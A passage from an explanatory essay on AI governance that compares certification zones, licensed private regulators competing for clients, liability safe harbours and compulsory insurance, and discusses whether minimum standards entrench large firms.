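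The great powers are the larger problem. The main nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but their interests in AI differ more, and each would suspect the others of using inspections to learn its secrets. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave inspections to each country's own regulator and might reserve seats on the governing board for the leading AI states. Importers would lose little by banning AI from an uncertified zone, but they would lose most of the best models by banning American or Chinese AI. The threat of a ban might therefore work on zones even if it never worked on the countries with the most dangerous technology.

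### Private regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators compete to find the cheapest way to achieve it. Companies can switch regulators.

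Private regulators recreate, within a single country, the competition between zones, because they need clients and clients have a reason to prefer a lenient regulator. Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, about a version of this idea introduced in California as SB 813, lists a race to the bottom among certifiers as a key challenge.

Hadfield and Clark propose that a regulator should keep its licence only if it achieves the results the government requires, so that regulators can compete on cost but not on leniency. Governments would audit the results and could suspend or cancel a licence. They would have perhaps five or ten regulators to watch, rather than 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to report rivals that cheat.

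Hadfield and Clark cite two past failures of oversight as warnings. Credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2008, were legally protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. Before two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the American aviation regulator had relied heavily on the company to certify its own aircraft and lacked the money to check properly. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model can't work if governments won't pay for oversight or don't want to regulate.

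Government audits of private regulators would work best where accidents are common. A government can count crashes among the cars each regulator oversees, but it can't wait for a biological attack to find out which regulator tests AI models badly. For that risk, Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group judge whether a regulator's tests justify high confidence. The market might also be too small to support several regulators, with only a handful of frontier developers as customers.

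In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a developer certified by a private regulator would be protected from ordinary injury lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also stay liable for harm from models it ran itself, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

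Ball proposes preventing a race to the bottom by punishing all of a lax regulator's clients together. If the government cancels the regulator's licence, every developer it certified loses protection, so careful firms have a reason to avoid a regulator that attracts careless ones. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $10 million a year, the protection is worth $100 million a year, and the developer would lose a year of protection if the licence were cancelled. The developer then gains on average by choosing the lenient regulator if the yearly chance of cancellation is below 10%. Developers would know that a government might hesitate to cancel a licence that several of its most important companies relied on.

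AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk also pays if the judgement is wrong. Insurers would have a better incentive than certifiers to judge the risk accurately, but as with Próspera's insurance, they would cover a disaster only up to the policy limit.

Neither version needs a treaty. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, a facial recognition company hires a private regulator licensed by Canada, Japan and the UAE, and can then sell in all three. The United States and China could each license only the regulators they trusted. A small zone could get good oversight cheaply by licensing regulators that a large market had already approved. It could also license a lax regulator, and would lose business only in countries that refused to accept that regulator. Ball thought in 2025 that AI had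 no path to global governance, and argued that private bodies could work across borders more easily than governments.

### Do minimum standards protect the biggest firms?

A standard that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a firm that brings in $5 billion and half that of one that brings in $10 million. Large firms also have more lawyers and engineers to help write the rules. Ball warns that regulators of complex industries often defer to the firms they supervise, and that teachers, doctors and lawyers could press a central AI regulator to block products that compete with them.

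Roberta Romano has argued that the Basel rules made the 2008 crisis worse by encouraging banks in many countries to hold the same kinds of assets. If every country follows one standard, a mistake in it affects them all, and no country tries an alternative that the others could learn from.

The usual reply is to exempt small firms and regulate results rather than methods. The tax floor and the main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies with large revenues, so they don't burden start-ups. But a revenue threshold would exempt a well-funded laboratory that trained a dangerous model and sold nothing. A threshold based on computing power would cover that laboratory, and developers that can afford training runs that large can usually afford to test the models.

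Romano's remedy keeps the common standard but lets a country depart from it if other regulators review the change first and monitor the results. AI regulators could do the same and allow more freedom where the people at risk have agreed to take part. Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals would probably pass such a review, because any harm would fall mostly on patients whom the state could monitor. Reviewers should reject a zone's proposal to test weaker protection against the theft of powerful models, because thieves could use a stolen copy anywhere.
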